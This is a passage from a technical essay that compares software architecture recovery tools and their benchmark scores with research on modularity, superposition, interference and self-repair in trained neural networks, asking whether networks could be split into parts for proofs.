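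No grouping of these files scores higher than 1.71. A real program has far too many possible groupings to score them all, so Bunch can use hill climbing, which makes a small change and keeps it if the score goes up. Moving store to the other group turns the third grouping in the table into the best one.

The score doesn't measure information hiding. Suppose check and tax both assume that prices are whole numbers of pence. If somebody switches to tenths of a penny, both files have to change, but neither calls the other and Bunch puts them in different groups. The memory layout in the flowchart design of the keyword index was a similar hidden link between modules.

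ACDC, another clustering tool, mainly looks for files that dominate others. One file dominates another if every path of dependencies leading to the second goes through the first. In the example, print dominates price and tax, and read dominates check. Nothing dominates store, because both read and print use it, so this rule would leave store on its own. A third tool, ARC, ignores dependencies and uses a statistical model of the words in names and comments to find files on similar topics.

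### Where the right answers come from

To score these tools, researchers need a reference architecture, a grouping of the code that someone who knows the system has approved. In *A Framework for Obtaining the Ground Truth*, Garcia, Krka and colleagues (2012) proposed working with an architect or engineer of the system, and tried this on Hadoop with an engineer from Yahoo. The researchers group the code using general principles, along with others specific to the application and its field. *Obtaining Ground-Truth Software Architectures* (Garcia, Krka and colleagues, 2013) argued for a suite of such references. For seven systems of between 70,000 and 280,000 lines, producing each reference took an average of 107 hours.

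Recovering the architecture of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, took two years of meetings and emails. Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Impact of Code Dependencies on Software Architecture Recovery Techniques*, first showed a Chromium developer the groups that ACDC had found. He said that most of them made no sense, and suggested starting from how the project organised its own modules. So the researchers built a draft from the folders and the build files, which list each component's source files, and corrected it with the developers' help. For example, the draft separated the components webkit_gpu and content_gpu because they were in different folders, although both use the graphics processor to display graphics.

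Another expert might have approved a different grouping. Lutellier and colleagues acknowledge this, but they had one reference per system and left comparing several references to future work. We therefore don't know how much experts would disagree, which makes the scores hard to interpret. If two Chromium developers working separately would agree only 80% of the time, a tool that scores 75% is doing very well.

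### What the tools scored

*A comparative analysis of software architecture recovery techniques* (Garcia, Ivkovic and Medvidovic, 2013) compared the output of recovery tools with eight reference architectures. ARC and ACDC usually did best, but even their results needed much improvement. One possible reason was poor input. The tools had worked from lists of which files include which others, and a file can include another without using anything in it. *Comparing Software Architecture Recovery Techniques Using Accurate Dependencies* (Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues, 2015) therefore gave the tools more accurate dependencies, and the 2017 study extended this work.

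The main measure is MoJoFM. It counts the files one would have to move and the groups one would have to merge to turn a tool's grouping into the reference, and converts the count to a percentage, with 100% for a perfect match. The table gives results from the 2017 study, using the dependencies between functions and variables in different files. For comparison, it includes k-means, a general-purpose clustering method, and the program's own folders:

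| System | Files | Groups in reference | ACDC | Bunch (better version) | k-means | Folders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash (command shell) | 373 | 14 | 57% | 52% | 55% | 57% |
| Hadoop | 591 | 67 | 41% | 28% | 29% | 63% |
| ArchStudio (design tool) | 604 | 57 | 77% | 53% | 39% | 88% |
| ITK (image processing) | 7,310 | 11 | 52% | 43% | 39% | 59% |
| Chromium | 18,698 | 67 | 73% | 43% | 43% | 69% |

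Bunch ran out of time on Chromium, so its score there is for an unfinished search.

The folders did at least as well as ACDC on four of the five systems. The exception was Chromium, even though its reference began as a draft based partly on folders. The tools do better by another measure, a2a, which ranks all of them above the folders on Bash, ITK and Chromium.

ACDC's 73% on Chromium is odd, given what the developer said about its groups. The score is probably high because ACDC produced more than 2,000 groups, and MoJoFM subtracts very little for merging small ones. A stricter measure counts a reference group as found only if the files it shares with one of the tool's groups make up more than half of the larger group. By that measure, ACDC found 17% of Chromium's groups, 7% of Hadoop's and none of ITK's.

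Lutellier and colleagues also gave the tools the components listed in the build files instead of individual source files, which meant that the developers had already done much of the grouping. The k-means score rose from 43% to 78% on Chromium and from 39% to 68% on ITK. ACDC got worse on both, but most of the other tools improved a lot.

### Recovery with language models

Language models have raised the scores considerably. *Semantic-Enhanced Automatic Refinement of Architecture Recovery Results Using LLMs* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SemRef, which uses a language model to improve another tool's grouping of files. The model summarises each file. When a file has stronger dependencies on another group than on its own, SemRef prompts the model to choose where the file belongs. The model also splits and merges groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. SemRef repeats the process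 until nothing changes.

Using GPT-4o-mini, SemRef raised the average MoJoFM score for the output of 10 tools on 9 systems from 39% to 67%. The best starting point was SARIF, a tool that already combines dependencies, folders and text. SARIF and SemRef together scored 82% on Bash, 79% on Chromium and 69% on Hadoop, all higher than the folders had scored in the 2017 study, though the two studies didn't use exactly the same files. Processing Chromium cost less than three dollars. GPT-4o-mini is an old model now, and most of the stronger models tested did somewhat better.

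There are reasons to discount these numbers a little:

- SemRef produces a hierarchy, and Zhang and colleagues scored it at the level where the number of groups was closest to the reference. An engineer without a reference couldn't choose that level. The average was 63% for the lowest level and 57% for the highest.
- Six of the nine references were public before the model's training data ended. The improvement was similar for the newer three on most measures, so memorised references probably don't explain much of it. But the model may also have read descriptions of these well-known programs. For Bash, it wrote a summary of the job-control code that resembled the developer's own published account.
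- On a strict measure, requiring an overlap of about two-thirds, the share of groups found rose only from 12% to 28%.

Other work also suggests that language models need help from the code's structure. *ArchAgent* (Pan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that giving the model information about dependencies made the recovered architectures more accurate. *SAKE* (Santilli, 2026) summarises an evaluation of four language models that were good at identifying a program's broad structure from its source code but struggled with finer patterns and complex relations between classes. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 about Hadoop's file system in an earlier test, roughly 60% of what it gave was wrong (a precision of 0.395).

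### Which clues a trained network has

Most of these methods depend on traces that people left in the code. The seven-line map of NetBSD was possible because programmers had put words like "pager" in file names. ARC needs names and comments, and SemRef's summaries presumably benefit from them too. Folders and build files record how the developers divided the program. When all of this failed for Chromium, researchers could still ask someone.

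A trained network has few such traces. People name its layers and weight matrices, but a name like "layer 12" gives a position rather than a purpose. Nobody has written comments on the individual weights. The people who trained the network never decided what a particular weight was for, so asking them wouldn't help.

Neural networks also lack function calls. A call in a program names or points to one particular function, and compilers follow conventions for passing arguments and returning results. An engineer can therefore often tell which functions call which, even in a compiled program without names. In a basic network layer, every output depends on every input unless the weight between them is zero. Researchers can still cluster neurons by the strength of their connections, but they don't have the short list of dependencies that Bunch starts with.

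Networks do have some advantages over software. As Simon and colleagues point out, anyone running a network can record every activation, whereas dependency tools for software sometimes miss calls through function pointers. Experience with similar systems may also help. The NetBSD developer could guess the structure because he knew other versions of Unix, and someone who has found induction heads in one transformer knows to look for them in the next. An analyst can therefore make a guess about a network and test it, much as Murphy and colleagues did with programs. The hard part is mapping the network onto the guessed structure, because nothing in a network corresponds to a file with "pager" in its name, and the analyst has to discover which activations belong to which box.

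If Olah is right that weights are like a binary, a compiled program without names would be a fairer comparison for a network than source code. Lutellier and colleagues mention earlier research that found dependencies from compiled code less useful for recovery than those from source code. The scores above are therefore probably too optimistic as a guide to networks. Nobody designed a network's parts, which also makes the scores less applicable.

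Recovery weakens premise 2, because engineers have found usable boundaries in finished code without design documents. Someone could then use L* to learn an assumption for such a boundary. But Chromium's developers had divided their project so that teams could update the parts independently, and the researchers who recovered its architecture were largely rediscovering that division. Their success is much weaker evidence that anyone could find boundaries in a system nobody had divided.

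The results offer some support for premise 4, by analogy. A recovered grouping shows which files belong to the pager, but not what the pager guarantees to the code that calls it. None of these studies used a recovered architecture in a proof, but this is only modest evidence because the engineers wanted to understand and maintain programs, not to prove anything about them. They could also tolerate a few misplaced files or a missing arrow, whereas a proof that assumed the pager never calls the file system could reach a false conclusion if the tool had missed a single such call.

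## The residual stream and superposition as obstacles to encapsulation

A transformer has nothing like a program's short list of calls, because its layers all communicate through one shared vector, the residual stream.

### One vector for every layer

In a mid-sized model, the vector for each token might have 4,096 entries. It starts as z₀, which represents the token alone. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer i as

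zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here aᵢ is the output of the attention heads and mᵢ is the output of an MLP, the part of a layer that works on each position separately. Both take the whole vector as input and add their results to it. After layer i, the vector is therefore z₀ plus everything layers 1 to i have added.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the residual stream connects every layer directly to every later one. Suppose layer 1 writes 3 × (1, 0) to a two-dimensional stream, and a neuron in layer 9 reads the stream by taking the dot product with (0.6, 0.8). The neuron receives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from layer 1, whatever the layers in between have added. In general, one layer writes through a matrix W_out, a later one reads through a matrix W_in, and the product W_in W_out gives the strength of the connection. Elhage and colleagues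 call the entries of this product virtual weights. They leave out normalisation, a rescaling of the vector discussed below. What a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer adds its negative.

Programmers would probably compare the residual stream to global variables, which any function can read or change, or to the shared memory in the flowchart design of the keyword index. Access to the residual stream is more restricted in some ways. The layers run in a fixed order, so a layer can't change what an earlier layer has already read at the same token, and each layer writes only once per token.

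In other ways the residual stream is worse than a global variable. A programmer can search the code for a global variable's name and find nearly every function that uses it, but the residual stream has no named variables to search for. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that read and write it, would not change the network's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any given entry to mean anything in particular.

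People designed the layers, but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, doubt that layers are natural boundaries. They cite evidence that a single representation can span several layers, and they don't think neurons or attention heads divide a network any better.

### More features than dimensions

Global variables also occupy separate memory cells, whereas features in a network can overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with very small networks. Each one had to compress a list x of n numbers, which stood for features, into a shorter vector h of m numbers and then recover the list:

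h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction for one feature, Wᵀ reads the features back along the same directions, and b adds an adjustable constant to each reading. When most features were active most of the time, the network kept the m most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, it kept more than m.

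The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store h = x₁ − x₂ and read the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.9 and x₂ is 0, both readings are exact. If x₂ is 0.4, h is 0.5 and the readings are 0.5 and 0, so both are wrong. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in 10,000. Training reduces the average error, so it favours this arrangement over dropping a feature. But the readings are still wrong on those inputs, so nobody can prove that they are correct on every input.

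Networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions stored features in pairs with opposite directions over a wide range of sparsity, which let them store about 60 features. At other levels of sparsity, the directions formed triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra. The data were artificial, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much these results apply to real networks.

### The size of the interference

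Large networks have many more dimensions, so most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. Rotating the space doesn't change the dot product of two random unit vectors u and v, so we can let u point along the first axis. The dot product is then the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

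Suppose a neuron reads one feature while 100 others are active, all at strength 1. The reading is off by the sum of 100 overlaps, each about 1/64 in size and either positive or negative. They mostly cancel, so the typical error is √100/64, or about 0.16. If any reading above 0.5 counts as the feature being present, an absent feature will look present about once in 1,500 readings. If all 100 overlaps had the same sign, the error would be 100/64, or about 1.6, which is larger than the feature's own strength of 1.

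Writing to one program variable leaves the others unchanged, which is why, under the frame rule, they can be left out of a proof about that write. In superposition, writing one feature slightly changes the value read for nearly every other, so a proof about one feature must cover all the features that might be active with it.

### Removing a layer

If parts of a network were encapsulated, disabling one might show what it contributes. McGrath and colleagues tried this on a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt and measured the change in the score of the model's preferred next token. If the normalisation is held fixed, the final score is the sum of contributions from all the layers, so they could also see how each later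 layer responded.

In their examples, another attention layer slightly later in the network contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally reduce the preferred token's score also reduced it less. For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. An earlier explanation was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model had been trained without it.

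Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later found the same thing on a smaller scale when they removed single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. Repair was common but incomplete, and both its size and the neurons responsible varied greatly from token to token. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

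Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from later layers. Before a model converts its final vector into scores, it divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing the head makes the vector shorter, and dividing by a smaller number makes the remaining contributions larger. Suppose a token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the removal increases the remaining contributions by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that rescaling accounts for 30% of the repair. Two parts can therefore affect each other through the length of the vector even if neither reads the other's direction.

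Compensation is weaker evidence against encapsulation than it may appear, because well-designed software can also have a backup that takes over when a component fails. Rushing and Nanda speculate that a signal marking a task as unfinished may stay in the stream until some head does the task, though they also mention evidence against the idea. Such a signal would be a reasonable interface if anyone could specify it precisely. Replacing a layer's output may also put the network into a state that no real input produces, and a proof about real inputs doesn't have to cover such states.

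McGrath and colleagues also found some independence between layers. Except for the layer that compensated, the remaining attention layers contributed almost exactly as much as before. This looks a little like Herbert Simon's near-decomposability, but it concerns only each layer's contribution to one score, and they caution that later layers may still have used information from the missing layer. A clearer lesson is that removing a part is a poor way to find out what its specification should say, because the score may hardly change even if the part was doing important work.

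### A shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) reports that some directions in the residual stream are much more widely shared than others. The researchers worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they looked for a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. To find these directions, they measured how small changes at one layer affect the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts.

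Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. It introduces the idea by comparing it with the small share of brain activity that people can notice and describe. About 25 of the directions are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. In the middle layers, an MLP responds about ten times as strongly to one of these directions as to a random one. Some attention heads specialise in copying these directions from one token to another.

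In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. When they swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's full representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside brought the new answer into the model's top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. When they also held the relevant J-space values fixed, swapping the rest had no effect.

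This last result is the closest these experiments come to showing an interface. When the model names a concept, the rest of the representation seems to influence the answer only through a small set of directions, each labelled with a word. That is more than an engineer gets from most undocumented binaries. An analyst might hope to specify what "soccer" in the J-space guarantees to the layers that read it.

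But the J-space doesn't carry everything that later layers depend on. The model wrote the next word of a passage in the correct tense even when the J-space contained no sign of the tense. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed at multi-step reasoning. The researchers say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules.

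Wide sharing is also a difficulty because if one layer were retrained to represent soccer along a different direction, every component that reads the old direction might need to change. A shared format can still be a good interface, as many are in software, but only if someone writes it down and checks that every component follows it.

### Private channels

Perhaps layers rarely read or overwrite each other's information. Each attention head writes to a comparatively small subspace, often with 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues (2021) observe that two heads can easily use subspaces that don't overlap. A later layer that reads only one of these subspaces would receive nothing from the other head. Training could then have produced private channels as a convention, even though the architecture doesn't enforce them.

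There is some evidence for channels. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces that later layers read, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) also reports that different functions can occupy separate subspaces even when they share neurons. These findings show that information reaches the intended component, but a private channel also requires that no other component read it.

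A proof would need that second half. The virtual weights W_in W_out from the writer to every later component outside the channel would have to be exactly zero. Anyone with the weights can check this without running the network, which is an advantage over testing. But the check would almost certainly fail, because ordinary gradient descent doesn't push these products to exactly zero when nearly zero works just as well.

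Even if channels did not overlap, normalisation would let a write to one change the readings from the others. Suppose the stream has length 100 and a head adds a vector of length 20 in an orthogonal direction. By Pythagoras, the new length is √(100² + 20²), or about 102, so after normalisation every other reading shrinks by about 2%. A proof of encapsulation would therefore need a limit on how much each channel can change the length of the whole vector.

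The residual stream also has too few dimensions to give every component its own channel. A stream with 4,096 dimensions can hold 32 separate channels of 128 dimensions each, and a model of that width might have 32 heads in every layer, so the heads of a single layer could fill the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By the 2021 paper's count, halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions have already written to the stream. Real channels may be much narrower than 128 dimensions, and later layers can reuse them, since some neurons and heads appear to delete what others have written. A proof that relied on this reuse would also have to show that, on every input, the old content is deleted before the channel is reused.

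### Bounded interference

A bound on interference would be enough, as with sensor error in the proof about the car in a crosswind. Digital circuits work despite noisy voltages because each gate turns a slightly wrong voltage back into a clean 0 or 1. A ReLU could do this job in a network, because adding a negative constant to its input makes it output exactly zero for any reading below a threshold. In the toy models, training produced small negative constants that removed some of the interference.

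To use this in a proof, someone would have to show that the total interference stays below the threshold on every permitted input. The simplest way is to find the largest overlap μ between any two features. If at most k other features are active, each at strength 1 or less, the error is at most kμ. With 100 other features active and a threshold of 0.5, μ would have to be below 0.005. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap three times that much.

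Training might find better directions than random ones, but there is a limit to how much better. By a theorem known as the Welch bound, if n directions share d dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this is again about 1/64 however the directions are arranged, so the simple method could cover at most 31 other active features.

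A better proof would have to use facts about which features can be active together. In the toy network with two features in one dimension, for example, the readings are exact as long as x₁ and x₂ are never both active, so a proof needs that as a precondition. The precondition could be easy to justify for some pairs, such as a feature for the first token of a text and one for the tenth. For most pairs, an analyst would have to prove it from the earlier layers, whose own readings suffer from interference. Errors can also grow, because the next MLP may respond about ten times as strongly to interference along the J-space directions as to interference elsewhere.

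Most of what researchers know so far about real networks comes from averages over samples of text, which can't supply such a bound. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal and preliminary note, describes a further problem, which affects Olah's earlier hope of reading each weight as a connection between two features. When features overlap, many of the connections calculated this way are only side effects of the overlap. The note calls these interference weights.

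In a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, and a feature in an actual language model showed the same pattern. An analyst therefore can't reliably remove interference by discarding small weights. The note offers two better ways to distinguish them, but both require too much computation for large models. Researchers already extract tens of millions of features from a model, which gives at least 10¹⁴ possible connections, and Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will eventually need billions.

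They lean towards thinking that people can ignore interference weights when studying a model's alignment, because these weights don't help the model do anything. They aren't fully convinced, and say this may be the pivotal question for analysing whole networks. Interference weights do affect the output, though, and are a suspected cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. A proof about every input must cover these examples too, so it can leave out the interference weights only after someone has bounded their combined effect.

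## How modular trained networks are when measured

Nothing in a transformer's architecture keeps one part from depending on any other, but training could still produce parts that are mostly independent. Researchers have looked for such parts by clustering neurons, masking weights, splitting weight matrices and rotating activations. They often call what they find "modular", though rarely in Parnas's sense.

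### Clusters of neurons

One approach treats the network as a graph, much as Bunch does with source files. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, made each neuron a node and joined neurons in adjacent layers by edges, each as strong as the absolute value of the weight between them. An algorithm then divided the neurons into k groups, aiming for a low normalised cut:

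n-cut = sum over all groups of (strength of the edges leaving the group) / (total edge strength at the group's neurons)

Suppose we pick a group at random, then pick one of the edge-ends in it with probability proportional to the edge's strength. The probability that the edge leads out of the group is n-cut/k. In the invoice program with six files, the best grouping has one dependency between its two groups and seven edge-ends in each group. Its n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, and dividing by the two groups gives a probability of 1/7, or 14%.

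Filan and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits and removed 90% of the weights. When divided into ten groups, the networks trained with dropout had an average n-cut of 6.69, which means a random step along the weighted connections had a 67% chance of leaving its group. Shuffling the weights within each layer raised the chance to 74%. All ten networks were more clusterable than every one of their 320 shuffled copies, so the difference isn't luck, but it is small. With four groups, the figures were 46% and 51%. Several large image classifiers were also more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

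This is the "dense clusters" sense of modularity, and it bears on none of the three tests (separable, encapsulated, specified). Testing whether a cluster is separable requires removing it. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) removed the part of each cluster that lay within a single layer, and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size in the same layer.

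An unusual number of clusters did more harm when removed than random groups did, but the average cluster often didn't. On a scale where 1 means as much harm as a random group, the average cluster scored 1.21 in one large image classifier and 0.68 in a smaller one. The harm was not specific to particular classes. If a cluster were responsible for recognising dogs, removing it should hurt accuracy on dogs far more than on lorries. In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method tested this way, the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit classes was smaller on average for clusters than for random groups.

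That is nearly the opposite of separability, at least if the functions are classes. The clusters may have other functions. A single image could often excite a whole cluster more strongly than a random group of neurons, so the neurons in a cluster probably respond to related features, such as a texture that helps with many classes. But the method doesn't identify a cluster's function, and Hod and colleagues present it as a way to screen for groups worth studying further.

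### Masks that isolate a function

One can start with a function and look for the weights that perform it, instead of finding groups of weights and asking what they do. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network and gave each weight an adjustable probability of being kept. They trained these probabilities on one function, with a penalty for keeping weights. After training, each weight is either kept or removed, and the kept weights form a subnetwork for that function.

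In one experiment, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, each below 100, and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. The table shows accuracy for an ordinary feedforward network and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that processes its input over several steps. Guessing would score 1%.

| Weights left in the network | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
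|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

The two sums are clearly separable. The second row is important because training a mask is a search that might find a subnetwork that can add but that the full network doesn't rely on. If that had happened, the remaining weights should still have been able to compute a + b.

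This modularity does not include reuse, however. The network learned addition twice, in different weights, so an analyst would have to verify it twice. A programmer would write one procedure for addition and call it twice, and one proof would cover both calls. Csordás and colleagues found the same lack of reuse when they trained a network on images of digits whose pixels they had scrambled in a series of different ways. The network used fresh weights in every layer for each scrambling until it began to run out of them, although a new first layer could have undone the scrambling and passed the result to the existing later layers.

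They also studied commands such as "jump twice", which a network had to translate into "JUMP JUMP". They trained a network on all the commands, then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared alone but never in a combination. The subset still contained every rule needed for the missing combinations. Even so, the subnetwork did badly on them, and the mask had removed almost half of the final-layer weights for the output JUMP. The network had apparently learned weights for particular combinations instead of one rule for "twice". (The penalty may exaggerate this, since it rewards dropping anything the subset can manage without.)

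For image classifiers, masks gave a different result from clusters. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that only one class needed, accuracy fell sharply on that class and little on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, whose images also tend to have blue backgrounds. So whether a classifier looks separable by class depends on whether the method for finding parts takes the classes into account.

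### One module per class

The software laboratory that splits classifiers into one module per class uses this kind of separability directly. Its summary, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse*, also describes later versions of the method for convolutional networks (2022) and recurrent networks (2023). With the recurrent version, someone can add a language to a translation model by adding a module, without retraining the model.

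Swappable modules are closer to what Parnas wanted than anything found by a clustering algorithm. But the boundaries between them come from the task's list of classes or languages, which people wrote. A module for "dog" presumably still takes a whole picture and outputs whether it shows a dog, so specifying the module would require a formula for what a dog looks like in pixels, which we don't have. The split makes the network easier to maintain, but it doesn't produce simpler intermediate claims that could be used in a proof.

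### Splitting the weights themselves

A single weight may also serve several functions at once. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore write each weight matrix as a sum:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term, called a subcomponent, measures how much of its input lies along the direction v and outputs that amount along the direction u. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. Earlier versions, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, recovered known mechanisms in toy models.

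A second neural network estimates how important each subcomponent is for a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training pushes these numbers down but requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when each subcomponent is multiplied by any factor from its g to 1. If g is 0, the subcomponent can be fully on, off or anywhere in between, in any combination with the others.

The effect of removing a subcomponent depends on which others are removed with it. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both should count as important.

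This measure is the closest in this literature to encapsulation, because it tests whether the output depends only on a few important parts, whatever the rest do. Trying every combination is infeasible, so the method samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They obtained about 10,000 working subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. When they weakened the others at random, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model reached after about 27% of its training. When they kept only the important subcomponents, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original reached after 8–12% of its training.

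The results were worse in the search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. After 20 steps, the divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. On the usual definition of divergence, a model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8, so the worst combinations did more damage than replacing the model with one that guesses uniformly.

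Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition isn't robust to such a search, though they doubt that complete robustness would be desirable. A proof about the real network wouldn't need that robustness, because every subcomponent there is fully on. The proof would still need a bound on the effect of everything the explanation leaves out, and the rise in loss shows that this effect is noticeable even on average. It would also have to establish which subcomponents matter for which inputs, and at present the only guide to that is another neural network.

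Still, many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles. In the attention layers they typically span several heads, which supports the doubts about whether heads are natural parts. Two of these subcomponents together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, with the result they expected. This seems promising, since a major reason for having modules is to make changes predictable.

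### Modules along other axes

In neuroscience, the standard evidence for separate functions is a double dissociation. Damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha and colleagues look for double dissociations in neural networks at three levels:

- Unit-level modularity: the two functions use different neurons.
- Orthogonal modularity: the functions use different directions, which a rotation of the activations can line up with separate coordinates.
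- Linear modularity: the same, but with any invertible linear map that doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others. The directions for the two functions needn't be perpendicular.

Each level includes the one before it. The method multiplies an activation vector h by a matrix Q and divides the result into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. Setting a block to zero and multiplying by Q⁻¹ gives a vector from which that block is missing. In recurrent networks, the researchers do this at every time step and measure the accuracy. The double-dissociation score is

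(smaller of the two intended drops) − (larger of the two unintended drops)

or zero if this is negative.

For example, some of the networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal that told them which to report. The intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on each. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on motion and 3.6 on colour. Removing the colour block lowered it by 31.4 points on colour and 2.6 on motion. The score is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This split needed a general linear map, since neither single neurons nor rotations gave a score much above zero.

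In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks each. They compared two of the tasks, which have little in common: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1.

| Activation function | Units | Rotation | Linear map |
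|---|---|---|---|
| softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

An earlier study had concluded that tanh networks lack the modular structure of softplus networks. At the level of neurons this is right, and even a search for a better assignment of neurons to tasks reached only 0.08. But the two tasks do separate along other directions. (Every rotation is also a linear map, so the drop from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from an imperfect search.)

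A flexible enough map might create a split that isn't in the network, so Saha and colleagues checked for this in the motion and colour networks. Random maps that stretched space by the same amounts scored 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The split therefore seems to be a real property of those networks.

The 0.47, however, is the best result over all the linear settings tried. For pairs of tasks that share part of their computation, the best scores were about 0.05 with softplus and almost exactly zero with tanh. In the motion and colour networks, removing the remainder lowered accuracy on both functions by about 15 points, so both also depend on something outside their own blocks.

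Storing two values along separate directions doesn't encapsulate them either, because tanh acts on each neuron individually, and a single application can make one value depend on the other. Suppose two neurons hold p + q and p − q, so that p and q lie along perpendicular directions. Half the neurons' sum gives p, and half their difference gives q. If p is 0.5 and q is 0, both neurons output tanh(0.5), or 0.46, and the reading for p is 0.46. If q changes to 1 while p stays at 0.5, the outputs are tanh(1.5) and tanh(−0.5), and the reading for p falls to 0.22.

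According to the paper's abstract, content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, also dissociate "under subspace ablation", but the experiments with these models used retrieval instead. The researchers trained the map on pairs of inputs, such as two pictures of the same scene in different artistic styles. They checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style and those in the content block shared its content.

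By this measure, the linear maps did well. In the vision transformer Swin-Base, same-style images were 16 times as common among the nearest neighbours in the style block as among those in the content block. Same-content images were 5 times as common among the nearest neighbours in the content block as among those in the style block. When the map could only reorder neurons, both ratios were close to 1. ResNet image classifiers were an exception, with ratios of at most about 1.25 even for linear maps. In the language models, linear maps also separated sentences with the same grammar from sentences with the same meaning much better than reordering did.

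Retrieval shows where a network represents information, but not whether the network uses it there. For example, each of the motion and colour networks had a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal well (R² = 0.77), yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The vision and language results therefore don't establish separability, and Saha and colleagues describe behavioural tests as a natural next step.

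### The case for internal interfaces

There is also a general argument, separate from these measurements, that networks must contain interfaces. Suppose one part of a network recognises objects and another plans movements. The planner can treat a cup and a knife differently only if it receives different activations for them. Those activations also have to mean the same thing each time, or the planner would often choose the wrong movement. A separate code for each of the many combinations of object, size and position would be wasteful, so the activations probably have a regular structure. If a third part later needs the planner, using the existing format should be easier than getting the planner to learn another. An analyst who worked out the format could then interpret all the activations that use it.

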